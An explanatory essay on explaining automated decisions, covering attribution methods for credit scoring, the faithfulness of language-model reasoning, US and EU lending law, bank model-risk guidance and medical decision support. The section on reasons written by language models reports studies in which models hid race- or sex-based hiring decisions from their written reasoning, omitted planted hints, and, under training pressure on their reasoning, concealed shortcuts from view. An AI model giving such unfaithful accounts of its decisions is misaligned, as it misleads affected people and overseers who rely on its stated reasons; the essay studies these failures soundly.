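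To compare inputs measured in different units, LIME can report the effect of a typical difference between people for each one. If incomes typically differ by €10,000, debts by €8,000 and missed payments by half a payment, the effects are 20, 24 and 5 points, so debt becomes the main reason. The simple formula works only for applicants close to this one. For example, it would give the typical applicant 75 points, when her real score is 70.

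A **counterfactual explanation** states a change in the inputs that would have changed the output. Ed Felten's test produces such an explanation by changing one fact and rerunning the model. For example, this applicant would have got the loan if she had earned €35,000, owed €6,600 or missed no payments.

| Method | Question it answers | Income | Debt | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | What accounts for the gap between her and a typical applicant? | −17.5 points | −12.5 points | −10 points |
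| LIME | Which typical difference would move her score most? | 20 points | 24 points | 5 points |
| Counterfactual | What would have got her the loan? | €5,000 more | €3,400 less | None |

All three answers are true of the model. The missed payment comes last in both rankings, yet removing it alone would have got her the loan. If she never missed a payment, the mistaken record of one is the most useful thing the lender could tell her about. If she did miss it, she can't undo it, so knowing about the debt would help her more.

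The starting point matters just as much. Suppose the lender compares her with someone who earns €35,000, owes €2,000 and has missed no payments. That person also scores 70, but the Shapley shares become −22 for debt, −10 for the missed payment and −8 for income. Income drops from first place to last, although neither the applicant nor the model has changed. The lender should therefore choose the comparison before it sees any results, or it could pick the one that gives the least awkward reason. Even a faithful answer can't show that the refusal was right, because the model's rule may be bad.

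### Checking an explanation against the model

The most direct test is to change the factor the explanation names and see whether the output changes. If the applicant had a typical income of €40,000, her score would rise by 20 points. Her Shapley share for income was 17.5 rather than 20 because it averages the effect of income over the different orders in which the factors can be changed, so a tester should look for a change in the right direction and of roughly the right size.

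A true reason can fail this test if the tester looks only at the final decision. Suppose a lender refuses everyone with a recent bankruptcy and everyone who earns less than €20,000. An applicant to whom both rules apply will still be refused if only one of these facts changes. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) examines such cases and finds that an explanation can be faithful to the rules and still give the applicant no recourse. The tester should change the named factors together as well as separately, and the lender should tell the applicant about both rules.

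Another test is to generate the explanation again and compare the results. In *How should AI decisions be explained?*, Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) list two requirements: identical inputs should give identical explanations, and slightly different inputs should give slightly different ones. SHAP and LIME often fail to meet these requirements because they rely on random samples.

*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) measured both problems with a model that uses US census data to predict who earns more than $50,000. Patel explained the model's outputs for 120 people, then replaced each person's exact age with the midpoint of an age band and explained the outputs again. Depending on the bands, the yes-or-no prediction changed for only 0.8% to 5.8% of people, but SHAP's figure for age changed more than it normally would between runs on the same data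 for 45% to 94% of people. The ranking of the inputs hardly changed. LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP from one run to the next, and in four of the six comparisons, switching to age bands affected its figures no more than running it again did.

Rounding people's ages also changes the model's inputs, so some of the change in the explanations may be faithful. The same may be true of Pratama and Tseng's credit model, where changing the inputs by about 1% moved the predicted chance of default by an average of 7.8 percentage points. If a model is that unstable, a faithful explanation of it will be unstable too, and the lender should fix the model first.

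Comparing methods is less decisive. For the same credit model, SHAP and LIME agreed on eight of the ten most important inputs but not on their order. LIME ranked home ownership first, while SHAP ranked it eleventh. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of the practitioners interviewed had encountered such disagreements at work. In a separate survey, 86% of responses described either an arbitrary way of choosing between explanations, such as picking a favourite method, or no way at all. Fresz and colleagues also know of no established way to settle a disagreement.

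Two methods can disagree without either being wrong, as with the refused applicant, where income and debt were each the right answer to a different question. A disagreement is more worrying if it remains after the tester applies both methods to the same question and comparison group. Some reasons are safer to report than others. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) found that SHAP ranked the strongest and weakest predictors of credit-card default consistently across different models, but was less consistent about those in between.

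Agreement between SHAP and LIME doesn't prove that an explanation is true of the model. Both methods test the model on invented people, for example by combining one person's income with another's debt. Patel cites earlier work showing that a developer can exploit this to make a biased model's explanations look harmless. An auditor who suspects this should test the model on real files, changing one fact at a time and avoiding unlikely combinations.

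The explanation software needs testing as well. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* reports that an obvious way of reading LIME's results reversed every explanation, so that factors that raised the output appeared to lower it. It now guards against this error by running LIME on a model whose output is known to rise with one input and checking that LIME reports a rise. Any lender could run the same test before sending its first letter.

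An explanation can pass every test and still mislead. In Pratama and Tseng's credit model, a past default ranked sixteenth of 17 inputs by importance. Past defaults still mattered because they had lowered the applicant's loan grade, which ranked second. A rejection letter based on this ranking would cite the grade but omit the default that lowered it.

Imperfect attributions can still help developers. A developer looks through thousands of them for a pattern, such as a postcode that keeps appearing near the top, and then investigates it by other means. A false lead wastes an afternoon, which is much less harmful than the same mistake in a refusal letter, where an applicant could spend a year paying off the wrong debt. Rudin objects that developers then have two models to debug instead of one. That is a good reason to try a readable model first, but not to discard clues about a complex one.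 Organisations can reasonably use an attribution internally before it is reliable enough to send to anyone.

### Reasons written by language models

A language model can explain a decision in fluent prose, which people often find more convincing than a table of numbers. It writes the explanation as it writes anything else, by repeatedly predicting what text should come next. It has learned from so many plausible reasons for rejecting a candidate that it can supply one for almost any rejection. Nothing in this process ensures that the reason matches what led to the decision.

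Asking the model to reason in writing before it answers may help, because the answer can then depend on the text, though it can also depend on factors the text leaves out. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes *incomplete* explanations, which omit a factor that influenced the answer, from *unsound* ones, which cite a factor that didn't.

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found that language models gave incomplete explanations of hiring decisions. The researchers gave the models real résumés, changed the names to suggest a different race or sex, and told the models not to discriminate. In a simple test, the models treated the groups almost equally. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company or an instruction to accept only the top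 10%, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates.

One of the models, Claude 4 Sonnet, changed its decision with the candidate's apparent race or sex on 63 résumés that were examined. Its written reasoning never mentioned either. An employer reading all 63 explanations would have found no sign of bias, but running the same résumé under two names exposed it. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) automates this kind of test for hiring, lending and admissions. It varies one characteristic at a time and reports those that change the model's decisions without appearing in its reasoning.

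Other tests plant a known influence and check whether the model's explanation acknowledges it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) put hints into 498 multiple-choice questions for 12 models whose parameters are public. When a hint changed the answer, the explanation acknowledged it between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model, so even the best model left out the real influence about one time in ten. In earlier tests, the rate was as low as 39% for DeepSeek-R1 and 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

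Researchers can also remove a stated reason to see whether the decision changes. In *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), language models judged whether patients were eligible for clinical trials. The researchers edited the records of rejected patients to remove the stated grounds for rejection. The best of the ordinary language-model systems changed its decision in only 65.0% of cases, and another did so in 48.9%. Some patients whose rejection stood may have been ineligible for other reasons missing from the explanation. Such an explanation would be incomplete rather than unsound, but it would still mislead a patient who relied on it.

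The written steps matter more in some models than in others. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested 16 leading models and found that in most general-purpose ones, fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary for the answer. For OpenAI's o4-mini, the figure was 74% to 88% on five of six tasks. Karvonen and Marks suggest that reasoning may be more faithful on hard problems, where the model needs the steps to reach an answer. Screening a résumé doesn't require much reasoning, so the reasons the model writes down can easily differ from the actual basis for its decision.

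Some researchers are more optimistic. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that models' self-explanations do help people predict their behavior. In one failure it reports, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a person earned more than $50,000 and gave occupation as the main reason, but reversed its prediction when the researchers changed the person's race and marital status and kept the occupation the same. Explanations that usually help may be enough for a developer, but someone who has lost a job or been denied a loan needs the explanation of her own case to be true.

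Training a model to write more acceptable reasons can make those reasons less faithful. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google analysed a small training run, not part of any released model, that acted directly on the model's written reasoning. During the run, the share of the model's shortcuts that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26%, while mentions of them in the reasoning fell by 61%. In a comparable run that did not train the reasoning directly, mentions stayed roughly constant. An employer that penalised a hiring model for mentioning race could similarly remove the mentions without removing the bias.

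A lender might try to avoid these problems by computing an attribution and asking a language model only to put it into words. Pratama and Tseng did this for an applicant who earned $92,000 and wanted to borrow the same amount. The text listed the applicant's age, income and plan to start a business as reasons against the loan, although all three had lowered the predicted risk. It omitted the size of the loan, which had raised the risk most. This was a single case with a small, old language model, so it doesn't show how often such errors happen. Pratama and Tseng recommend checking automatically that the text names only the factors supplied, correctly states whether each raised or lowered the risk, and includes the factor with the largest effect. If the text fails the check, the lender can send a standard letter instead.

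Testing an explanation against the model helps but doesn't guarantee that the explanation is faithful. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) tested a system that sorts alerts about possible money laundering and generates statements about what would have changed each decision. Adding a step that tests these statements raised the share that were correct from 41% to 58%.

A safer approach is to have the stated reasons produce the decision. The clinical-trial study's own system derives both its verdict and its reasons from the same formal conditions, so the reasons it gives are the ones behind the verdict. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, proposes something similar for benefit claims. Since a decision tree can't replace a language model that reads documents, the language model would extract facts such as income and residency, and a readable network of probabilities, designed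 by experts, would do the reasoning. Leonelli hasn't tested the design and considers translating text into facts an unsolved problem. If the language model misreads a claimant's income, the network will reason correctly from the wrong figure, but the figure will be in the record, where the claimant can check it against her payslip.

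## The reasons lenders and other financial firms must give

When a lender refuses someone credit, the law usually entitles the applicant to reasons, however complicated the lender's model is. American law requires the lender to name the main factors in its decision but not to explain how they affected it. European law requires the lender to explain more about how it used the applicant's data, though courts have only recently settled how much more.

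### United States: naming the main factors

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), passed in 1974, bans discrimination in consumer and business lending. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements it through Regulation B. A lender that denies a consumer credit must either state its specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them.

*Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, a guide from the trade association America's Credit Unions, quotes the main requirements. A lender must give specific reasons, including the principal ones. It can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet its internal standards, so "the system decided" isn't enough. But it doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can write "length of residence" without adding that she had moved too recently.

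The CFPB's official interpretation of Regulation B doesn't set the number of reasons a lender must give for refusing credit, though it discourages listing more than four. It also requires a lender that uses a scoring system to name the factors the system actually scored, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if the applicant wouldn't see what they have to do with repayment. The lender must therefore disclose the true cause of the refusal, but doesn't have to show that it was a good reason.

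The interpretation describes two acceptable ways to pick the principal reasons from a scorecard. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who barely passed or for all applicants. The figures below are invented.

| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
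| Payment history | 20 | 28 | 8 | 35 | 15 |
| Debt | 15 | 24 | 9 | 26 | 11 |
| Time at address | 5 | 8 | 3 | 14 | 9 |

Debt is the top factor under one method, and payment history is the top factor under the other. A lender that named only the top factor could therefore lawfully give either one, but it would do better to name both.

This arithmetic works only if each factor adds points independently of the others. If the factors interact, the lender needs an attribution method such as Shapley values and must check whether the method is accurate for its model. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models Factsheet* (2026) recommends validating each technique in the context where the lender will use it.

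Under a second statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender must name the company that supplied any consumer report that contributed to a refusal, as PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes. If the report wrongly lists a stranger's debt, the applicant then knows which company to dispute it with.

### The withdrawn circulars

The CFPB issued two circulars on how these duties apply to complex models. The first, from 2022, said that lenders using complex algorithms must still give specific reasons. The second (CFPB, 2023) said that a lender couldn't tick the nearest item on the sample refusal form's checklist of common reasons if the real reason was something else. It had to disclose the real reason, even if that would surprise the applicant.

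CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that the bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025. They were among 67 documents it withdrew together, which Krieg DeVault's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Guidance Documents* attributes to a general policy that even lawful guidance should return only if it is necessary to reduce compliance burdens. That policy is not a finding that the circulars misread the law.

The withdrawal also changed less than it might seem to. The 2023 circular's central requirement, that reasons must "relate to and accurately describe" the factors, came from the official interpretation, which the CFPB did not withdraw. According to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, the CFPB's 2026 overhaul of Regulation B left the rules on refusal notices alone. A lender still can't excuse a vague notice by pointing to the complexity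 of its model; the withdrawal only removed the CFPB's plain warning that it would reject that excuse.

### The end of the federal effects test

The 2026 overhaul did change what applicants can do about unequal results. A lending practice has a *disparate impact* if it looks neutral but harms a protected group more than others. From 1977, Regulation B recognised an "effects test", under which such a practice could be illegal even if the lender didn't intend to discriminate. The lender could defend the practice by showing that it met a legitimate business need that no less unequal practice could meet as well.

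The CFPB's final rule was published on 22 April 2026 and took effect on 21 July. Regulation B now states that ECOA does not provide for the effects test. A neutral criterion can still be illegal if the lender designed or applied it as a stand-in for a protected characteristic, intending to favour or disfavour people.

The CFPB argues that ECOA, unlike some other anti-discrimination laws, has no language providing for disparate-impact liability (WBK, *CFPB Adopts Final Amendments to ECOA Regulations*). It also argues that the need to match the statute outweighs anyone's reliance on the old rule. Banks had objected that examiners used flawed statistics, for example by comparing a bank with "peers" that had been in a local market much longer (FindKnowDo, *OCC Drops "Disparate Impact" Oversight*).

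NCLC, which represents plaintiffs challenging the rule, replies that Congress had the effects test in mind. The congressional committees cited the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs*, which applied the test to employment, and Congress later amended ECOA several times without removing the test. In 2015 the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. It said courts should read anti-discrimination laws to cover such claims when the text refers to the consequences of actions and that reading fits the law's purpose.

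The dispute therefore depends on whether ECOA's ban on discrimination "on the basis of" certain characteristics refers to consequences. A judge could side with the CFPB by keeping closely to the statute's wording, or with its opponents by giving weight to the committee reports and five decades of practice. Judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute, and Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* calls it unclear whether they will accept the CFPB's. The National Fair Housing Alliance has sued in Washington to overturn the rule but has not asked the court to suspend it during the case. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that two more organisations sued in Massachusetts on 29 October.

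While the rule stands, a lender can give every applicant an accurate reason and still use a model that produces a large, avoidable gap between groups. Suppose the lender that refuses 300 of 1,000 women and 200 of 1,000 men with similar finances does so because its model counts length of residence. Each refused woman gets a letter that correctly gives "length of residence" as the reason. The letter gives her no reason to suspect the gap in refusal rates, which only the lender can easily calculate. Before July, someone who obtained the figures could have argued under Regulation B that another model would predict repayment as well with a smaller gap. Now they would have to prove that the lender intended to discriminate, or persuade a court that the CFPB has misread the statute.

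Lending models that have an unequal effect may still be unlawful under other laws. The Fair Housing Act covers mortgages and other loans secured on homes, although the federal housing department has proposed repealing its own disparate-impact regulation. Some state laws cover car loans, credit cards and personal loans, and New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that an unequal effect may be unlawful there. The Federal Reserve warned in November 2026, according to PYMNTS, that rent and employment records can act as proxies in lending. If a lender finds such a proxy in its model and keeps it, someone may argue that the lender is now using it intentionally. That argument might not succeed, because knowing about an effect isn't the same as wanting it, but it is another reason to replace the input.

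Colorado's AI law may bring the reasons American lenders give for refusing loans closer to those given in Europe. It was passed in 2024, has since been amended, and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The 2024 text covered lending and would have required more than Regulation B does. After an adverse decision, a company would have had to give the principal reasons, say how far the AI contributed, identify the types and sources of data, let the person correct wrong data and, where feasible, let them appeal to a human. Lenders' duties will come from the amended text, but many summaries describe the original.

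### European Union: explaining how the data counted

The GDPR's main rules on automated decisions are in Articles 22 and 15. Article 22 restricts *solely automated decisions*, those taken without meaningful human involvement, if they have legal or similarly significant effects. A lender may make one if, for example, it is necessary for a contract, but the applicant can then demand human intervention, give her view and contest the result. Under Article 15(1)(h), if she asks, the lender must give her "meaningful information about the logic involved" and tell her the significance and expected consequences of the processing.

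Credit agencies used to avoid explaining their scores by saying that the bank made the decision, even though the bank didn't know how the agency had calculated the score. The EU's Court of Justice closed this gap on 7 December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to contract with someone.

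In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025, the court considered what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated check found her creditworthiness too low. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a description of every step wouldn't be enough. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, though the court didn't prescribe any particular method.

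Earlier national rulings had often required less. Górski reports that an Amsterdam appeal court and Austria's Federal Administrative Court thought it enough to disclose the weights that applied across all cases. These weights can mislead an individual if, for example, income counts for half of the score on average but a poor credit history decides her case.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied the European rulings in four SCHUFA cases on 21 October 2026. Each claimant already had a letter listing the scores SCHUFA had passed on and a risk rating for each type of data, such as past defaults, recent credit applications and length of credit history. The claimants wanted to know how SCHUFA had arrived at these scores and ratings. According to Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, SCHUFA won all four appeals and the cases went back to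 the Dresden court for a new hearing, but the court's reasons favour consumers on the main point. If a score really decided whether a business would deal with someone, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed those ratings against one another.

The Dresden court must now check whether each score was decisive. That should be easier to show now that the federal judges have named six appeal courts that demanded too much proof from consumers. The judges also doubted whether the right covers SCHUFA's "base score", which SCHUFA calculates only for consumers themselves. Their doubt is understandable, since banks never receive the base score and so can't refuse anyone because of it, but it is probably the score most people know.

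### Trade secrets

Under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a European lender or credit agency that claims its method is a business secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the firm's interests against the applicant's and decides what the applicant may see. National law can't automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is involved. The German judges also rejected SCHUFA's general claim that explaining its weighting would reveal a protected algorithm.

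Górski finds that European courts generally don't entitle people to enough detail to recalculate their own scores, and that source code and exact parameters usually stay secret. This seems fair, because an applicant can dispute a missed payment without knowing the model's coefficients.

The conflict hardly arises under Regulation B, because an American lender can name debt and payment history as its reasons without revealing how it weights them. The American applicant gets less detail, but she doesn't have to sue to get a reason.

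### The Consumer Credit Directive

The GDPR leaves out refusals in which a person plays a real part, but the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, covers many of them. It gives consumers a right to an explanation whenever a creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data, so a bank can't avoid explaining by having an employee consider the score alongside other factors. The directive covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000 but not mortgages, and each country implements it through its own legislation.

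Under Article 18(8), the consumer can obtain a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its significance and effects on the decision. She can also give her view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision. Górski thinks Article 18(8) displaces Article 86 of the AI Act for consumer credit, because Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right to an explanation.

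The directive puts the duty on the lender, so a bank that buys scores from an agency should make sure its contract entitles it to the information it must pass on.

The directive also limits what a lender may consider. Article 18(3) requires relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances, in proportion to the loan. A lender that refused people for their sock colour would find it very hard to meet that standard, however well sock colour predicted default, whereas in the United States it would mainly have to disclose that reason.

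### One refusal written three ways

The invented lender from the comparison of explanation methods could write to its refused applicant in any of these ways.

The vague version:

> We cannot offer you this loan because your application did not reach the score that our lending policy requires.

The technically complete version:

> You scored 30 and the cut-off is 40. The score is 40 + income − debt × (60 − income) / 10 − 10 × missed payments, with income and debt in thousands of euros. Compared with our reference applicant, your Shapley values were −17.5 for income, −12.5 for debt and −10 for missed payments.

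The usable version:

> We refused your application because your income is low for the amount you owe and our records show a missed card payment in March. An automated system scored you on three figures: an income of €30,000, debts of €10,000 and one missed payment. You scored 30, and we refuse applicants who score below 40. You would have reached 40 without the missed payment, with debts of €6,600 or with an income of €35,000. If a figure is wrong, or if we should know something else about your situation, you can write to Anna Berg in our lending team, who will review the assessment and can reverse the decision.

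The verdicts below are the author's.

| Letter | Regulation B | GDPR and Consumer Credit Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | Fails, because a missed qualifying score isn't a specific reason | Fails, because it explains nothing about how the lender used her data |
| Technically complete | Probably passes, because it names the factors and their relative importance | Fails, because most applicants couldn't understand it |
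| Usable | Passes once the lender adds the standard anti-discrimination notice and names any credit agency it used | Should pass, if Anna Berg has real power to change the result |

A much shorter letter, listing only "income, debts, missed payment", would also satisfy Regulation B because it names the principal reasons accurately. It would probably fail in the EU because it doesn't explain how those reasons affected the result. A firm that lends in both places could use the third letter everywhere, with local notices added. That letter should state that its figures describe this decision, because the model may have changed by the time the applicant applies again.

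### Should the law require a justification?

Even the usable letter leaves out why a single missed payment should disqualify someone from a loan. Górski argues that the European right to an explanation, properly read by courts, already requires a reason of this kind. Attribution methods were created to meet developers' needs, and in studies that Górski took part in, lawyers who saw the results didn't know how to interpret them. A bank that sends such results to a consumer complies on paper but leaves her no better able to object, which Górski calls a "regulatory fiction".

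This view has some legal support. The directive calls for an explanation of the significance and effects of the automated processing as well as its logic. Under European data protection guidelines, organisations should explain why they consider the data they use pertinent and why a profile is relevant to the decision. Górski adds that Berlin's data protection authority was the first to require a justification for an automated decision.

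The best reply is that a justification is easier to fake than an explanation. If a bank's model refused someone a loan because she had moved house three times, the bank could still send her a persuasive letter about her debts, citing the right clause of its lending policy. Every sentence in the letter might be true, but it would hide the reason she was refused. Unlike a judge, whoever drafts such a letter can no longer change the decision. Górski partly concedes the problem, accepting that justifications written by language models may only seem convincing, and proposes supporting them with logical rules drawn from experts' knowledge of the scoring system.

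The reply succeeds against a proposal to replace explanations with justifications, but Górski wants the law to require both. The bank should then first establish which factors drove the score, as Regulation B and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* both require, and then defend its use of them. If it can't defend counting three house moves, it should change the model rather than the letter.

A lender could also object that nobody has a right to a loan, so it shouldn't have to show that its policy is wise. American law largely doesn't require it to, and forbids only certain bad reasons. The objection is weaker in the EU, where Article 18(3) already requires lenders to use relevant information. A lender would need to add only a sentence to the letter to explain why the information is relevant.

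### What supervisors ask of a bank's own models

Banks also use models to trade, estimate their losses and decide how much capital to hold. In these cases the bank has to satisfy itself and its supervisor that the model works, but there is no applicant to send reasons to.

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7 in 2011, and it was the main American guidance on managing model risk for fifteen years. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced it on 17 April 2026. The OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted the same text. The OCC also rescinded its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026).

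Under the new guidance, reviewers validate a model by examining whether its design makes sense, comparing its outputs with what later happened, and continuing to monitor it as markets and customers change. Reviewers should be expert and independent, with enough standing in the bank to get the model changed. If a model's theory is hard to assess, they may instead use interpretability measures or compare the model with others. The guidance therefore treats an explanation as one form of evidence among several.

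A bank can learn a lot about a trading model by comparing its estimates with outcomes. This check, called back-testing, doesn't require an explanation of any single estimate. Suppose a model estimates a daily loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of days. Over 250 trading days, the bank would expect to exceed it two or three times. Five or more would happen by luck in about one year in nine, which is a reason to look closer. Ten or more would happen by luck less than once in 3,000 years, so the bank should conclude that the model understates its risk. But a record from a calm year is little evidence of how the model will perform in a crash, so the bank also needs to understand the model's assumptions.

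The same check is weaker for a credit model, because the bank can't observe whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. The guidance also defines model risk as potential adverse financial consequences, so a model could pass the bank's validation and still treat applicants badly.

SR 26-2 is mild in other ways. The agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors won't criticise a bank just for ignoring it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of the law. The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in *American Banker*, criticised that exclusion for leaving bankers to sort out the risks themselves.

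The OCC (2026) partly filled this gap on 4 November with a framework for its examiners. The framework, which calls AI "super intelligence" following a presidential order, covers uses from credit decisions to trading. Examiners may grade a system by the consequences of failure, how much power the bank has given it and the degree of human oversight. Technical sophistication matters less, so a simple program that can send payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

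Explainability is one risk factor in the OCC's framework, alongside reversibility and the effect on customers, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The law firm stresses that the framework creates no new requirements for banks. State regulators, who supervise about 79% of American banks, published their own examination questions and risk tiers in September, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

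The framework leaves a bank's existing legal duties unchanged, which matters most for language models. Suppose a bank uses a language model to read loan applications and recommend refusals. SR 26-2 doesn't cover the model, and the OCC's framework only suggests what examiners might ask about it. Regulation B still requires the bank to name the factors that actually led to each refusal. The model's stated reasons may not be the real ones, so the bank has to test them before copying them into a letter.

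## What doctors and patients need before acting on a medical output

Most patients never get a letter giving reasons, as a refused loan applicant does. A doctor who follows an AI's output can instead defend her decision by examining the patient, pointing to test results, or citing how often the system has been right. Which of these is enough depends on what the output is for. The judgements in the table are the author's.

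| Use | Who can check the output | When an error shows | What the patient should hear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading an image | A radiologist, from the same image | Days for a false alarm, perhaps years for a missed tumour | The finding, how sure it is, and whether only the AI saw it |
| Warning of deterioration | A nurse at the bedside | Hours | Nothing before the check, then what the nurse found |
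| Recommending treatment | A doctor who can see the data and evidence behind it | Weeks, or never | Risks, benefits, alternatives, and the AI's part in the choice |
| Refusing insurance cover | The patient's own doctor and a clinician at the insurer | Perhaps never | The specific reason, the rule applied and how to appeal |

A radiologist can check an AI's finding without any explanation, because she has the scan in front of her. A nurse can likewise examine a patient after an alert, but when the system raises no alert, it gives her no reason to look.

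Treatment recommendations are harder to learn from. If a patient gets worse, nobody sees how she would have done on another drug, so evidence of how well the recommendations work has to come from trials or from comparisons of many similar patients. A patient whose insurer refuses to cover a scan may also never find out what it would have shown if she goes without it. The insurer saves money when it wrongly refuses, so it has less reason to look for the mistake.

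### The reasons doctors give without AI

Doctors don't always know how they reached a decision either. Menon, Omar and colleagues point out in *Lessons from Clinical Communications for Explainable AI* that doctors sometimes rely on intuition and afterwards explain the decision by fitting it to a valid line of reasoning. For example, an experienced doctor senses that a child is seriously ill and orders blood tests. In her notes, she gives a fever of 39.5°C and a fast pulse as the reasons, though she may first have been alarmed by the way the child lay in his mother's arms.

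The note is still useful because a colleague can check whether the child had a fever and whether such a fever calls for blood tests. A fair comparison applies the same test to an AI's output by checking whether somebody can point to true findings that support the treatment. After an unexplained sepsis alert, a doctor can often do this by examining the patient.

If a doctor gives antibiotics because a sepsis alert sounded and then writes "clinical suspicion of sepsis", anyone who later investigates a bad outcome will blame her judgement and miss the software's role. Her notes should record the alert and, separately, what she found herself.

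### Whether explanations help doctors

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued that a doctor can't use an explanation of a single case to judge whether to trust the output. Their main example is the heat map, which colours the parts of an image that most affected the result. On a chest X-ray that a model has labelled as pneumonia, the map may colour a large patch of lung. The doctor learns which region mattered but not which feature of it, and she is likely to assume it was the feature she would have used herself. They recommended that hospitals rely on thorough testing instead, and saw explanations as more useful to developers and auditors.

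The objection is weaker when the inputs are a short list of measurements. If a sepsis score is high because someone typed a pulse of 180 instead of 80, a nurse could spot the mistake at once in a list of the main inputs.

Jabbour and colleagues tested the effect of explanations in a randomised study published in *JAMA* in 2023. They gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. Some of the AI predictions came from a sound model and others from a deliberately biased one, which might, for example, predict pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw heat maps, and those for the biased model highlighted parts of the X-ray unrelated to the disease. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how their accuracy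 changed with AI, in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered about two of the 11 points lost with the biased model, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The true benefit could have been as large as seven points, so the study doesn't rule out a benefit from heat maps. But it does show that doctors can look at plain evidence of a fault and still follow the faulty output.

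Later research hasn't changed the picture much. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both a prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map wasn't statistically significant.

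In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, a 2024 study, explanations helped, but the researchers used only cases where the AI's advice was correct, so a clinician who believed everything the AI told her would have got a perfect score. A study has to include wrong advice to show whether explanations improve judgement or just make people more likely to follow the AI.

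Language models raise the same problem. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, 50 American doctors watched a video of a patient with chest pain, answered questions about the patient's care, and could then revise their answers with help from GPT-4. Their accuracy rose from 47% to 65% when the patient was a white man and from 63% to 80% when the patient was a Black woman, about the same gain. But no group reconsidered its answers without the AI, so part of the gain might have come from the second look alone.

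Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave a language model's advice on six written cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Doctors who got sound advice scored 84.9%, while those who got deliberately wrong advice on three of the cases scored 73.3%. The study was small, but the drop is close to the one Jabbour and colleagues found with a different kind of AI.

In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, the researchers shuffled the stated factors and their contributions for 10 cases, so that the reasons for each insulin dose were nonsense, and didn't tell the doctors. A hospital can run a similar test on its own explanations before relying on them. If its doctors accept doses as readily with shuffled reasons as with real ones, the explanations aren't helping them catch errors.

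### The American test: can the doctor review the basis?

In the United States, a developer can sometimes avoid regulation by giving doctors enough information to check the software's recommendations. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and these can include software. Under a 2016 statute, the 21st Century Cures Act, decision-support software is not a device if it meets all four of these conditions:

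- It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
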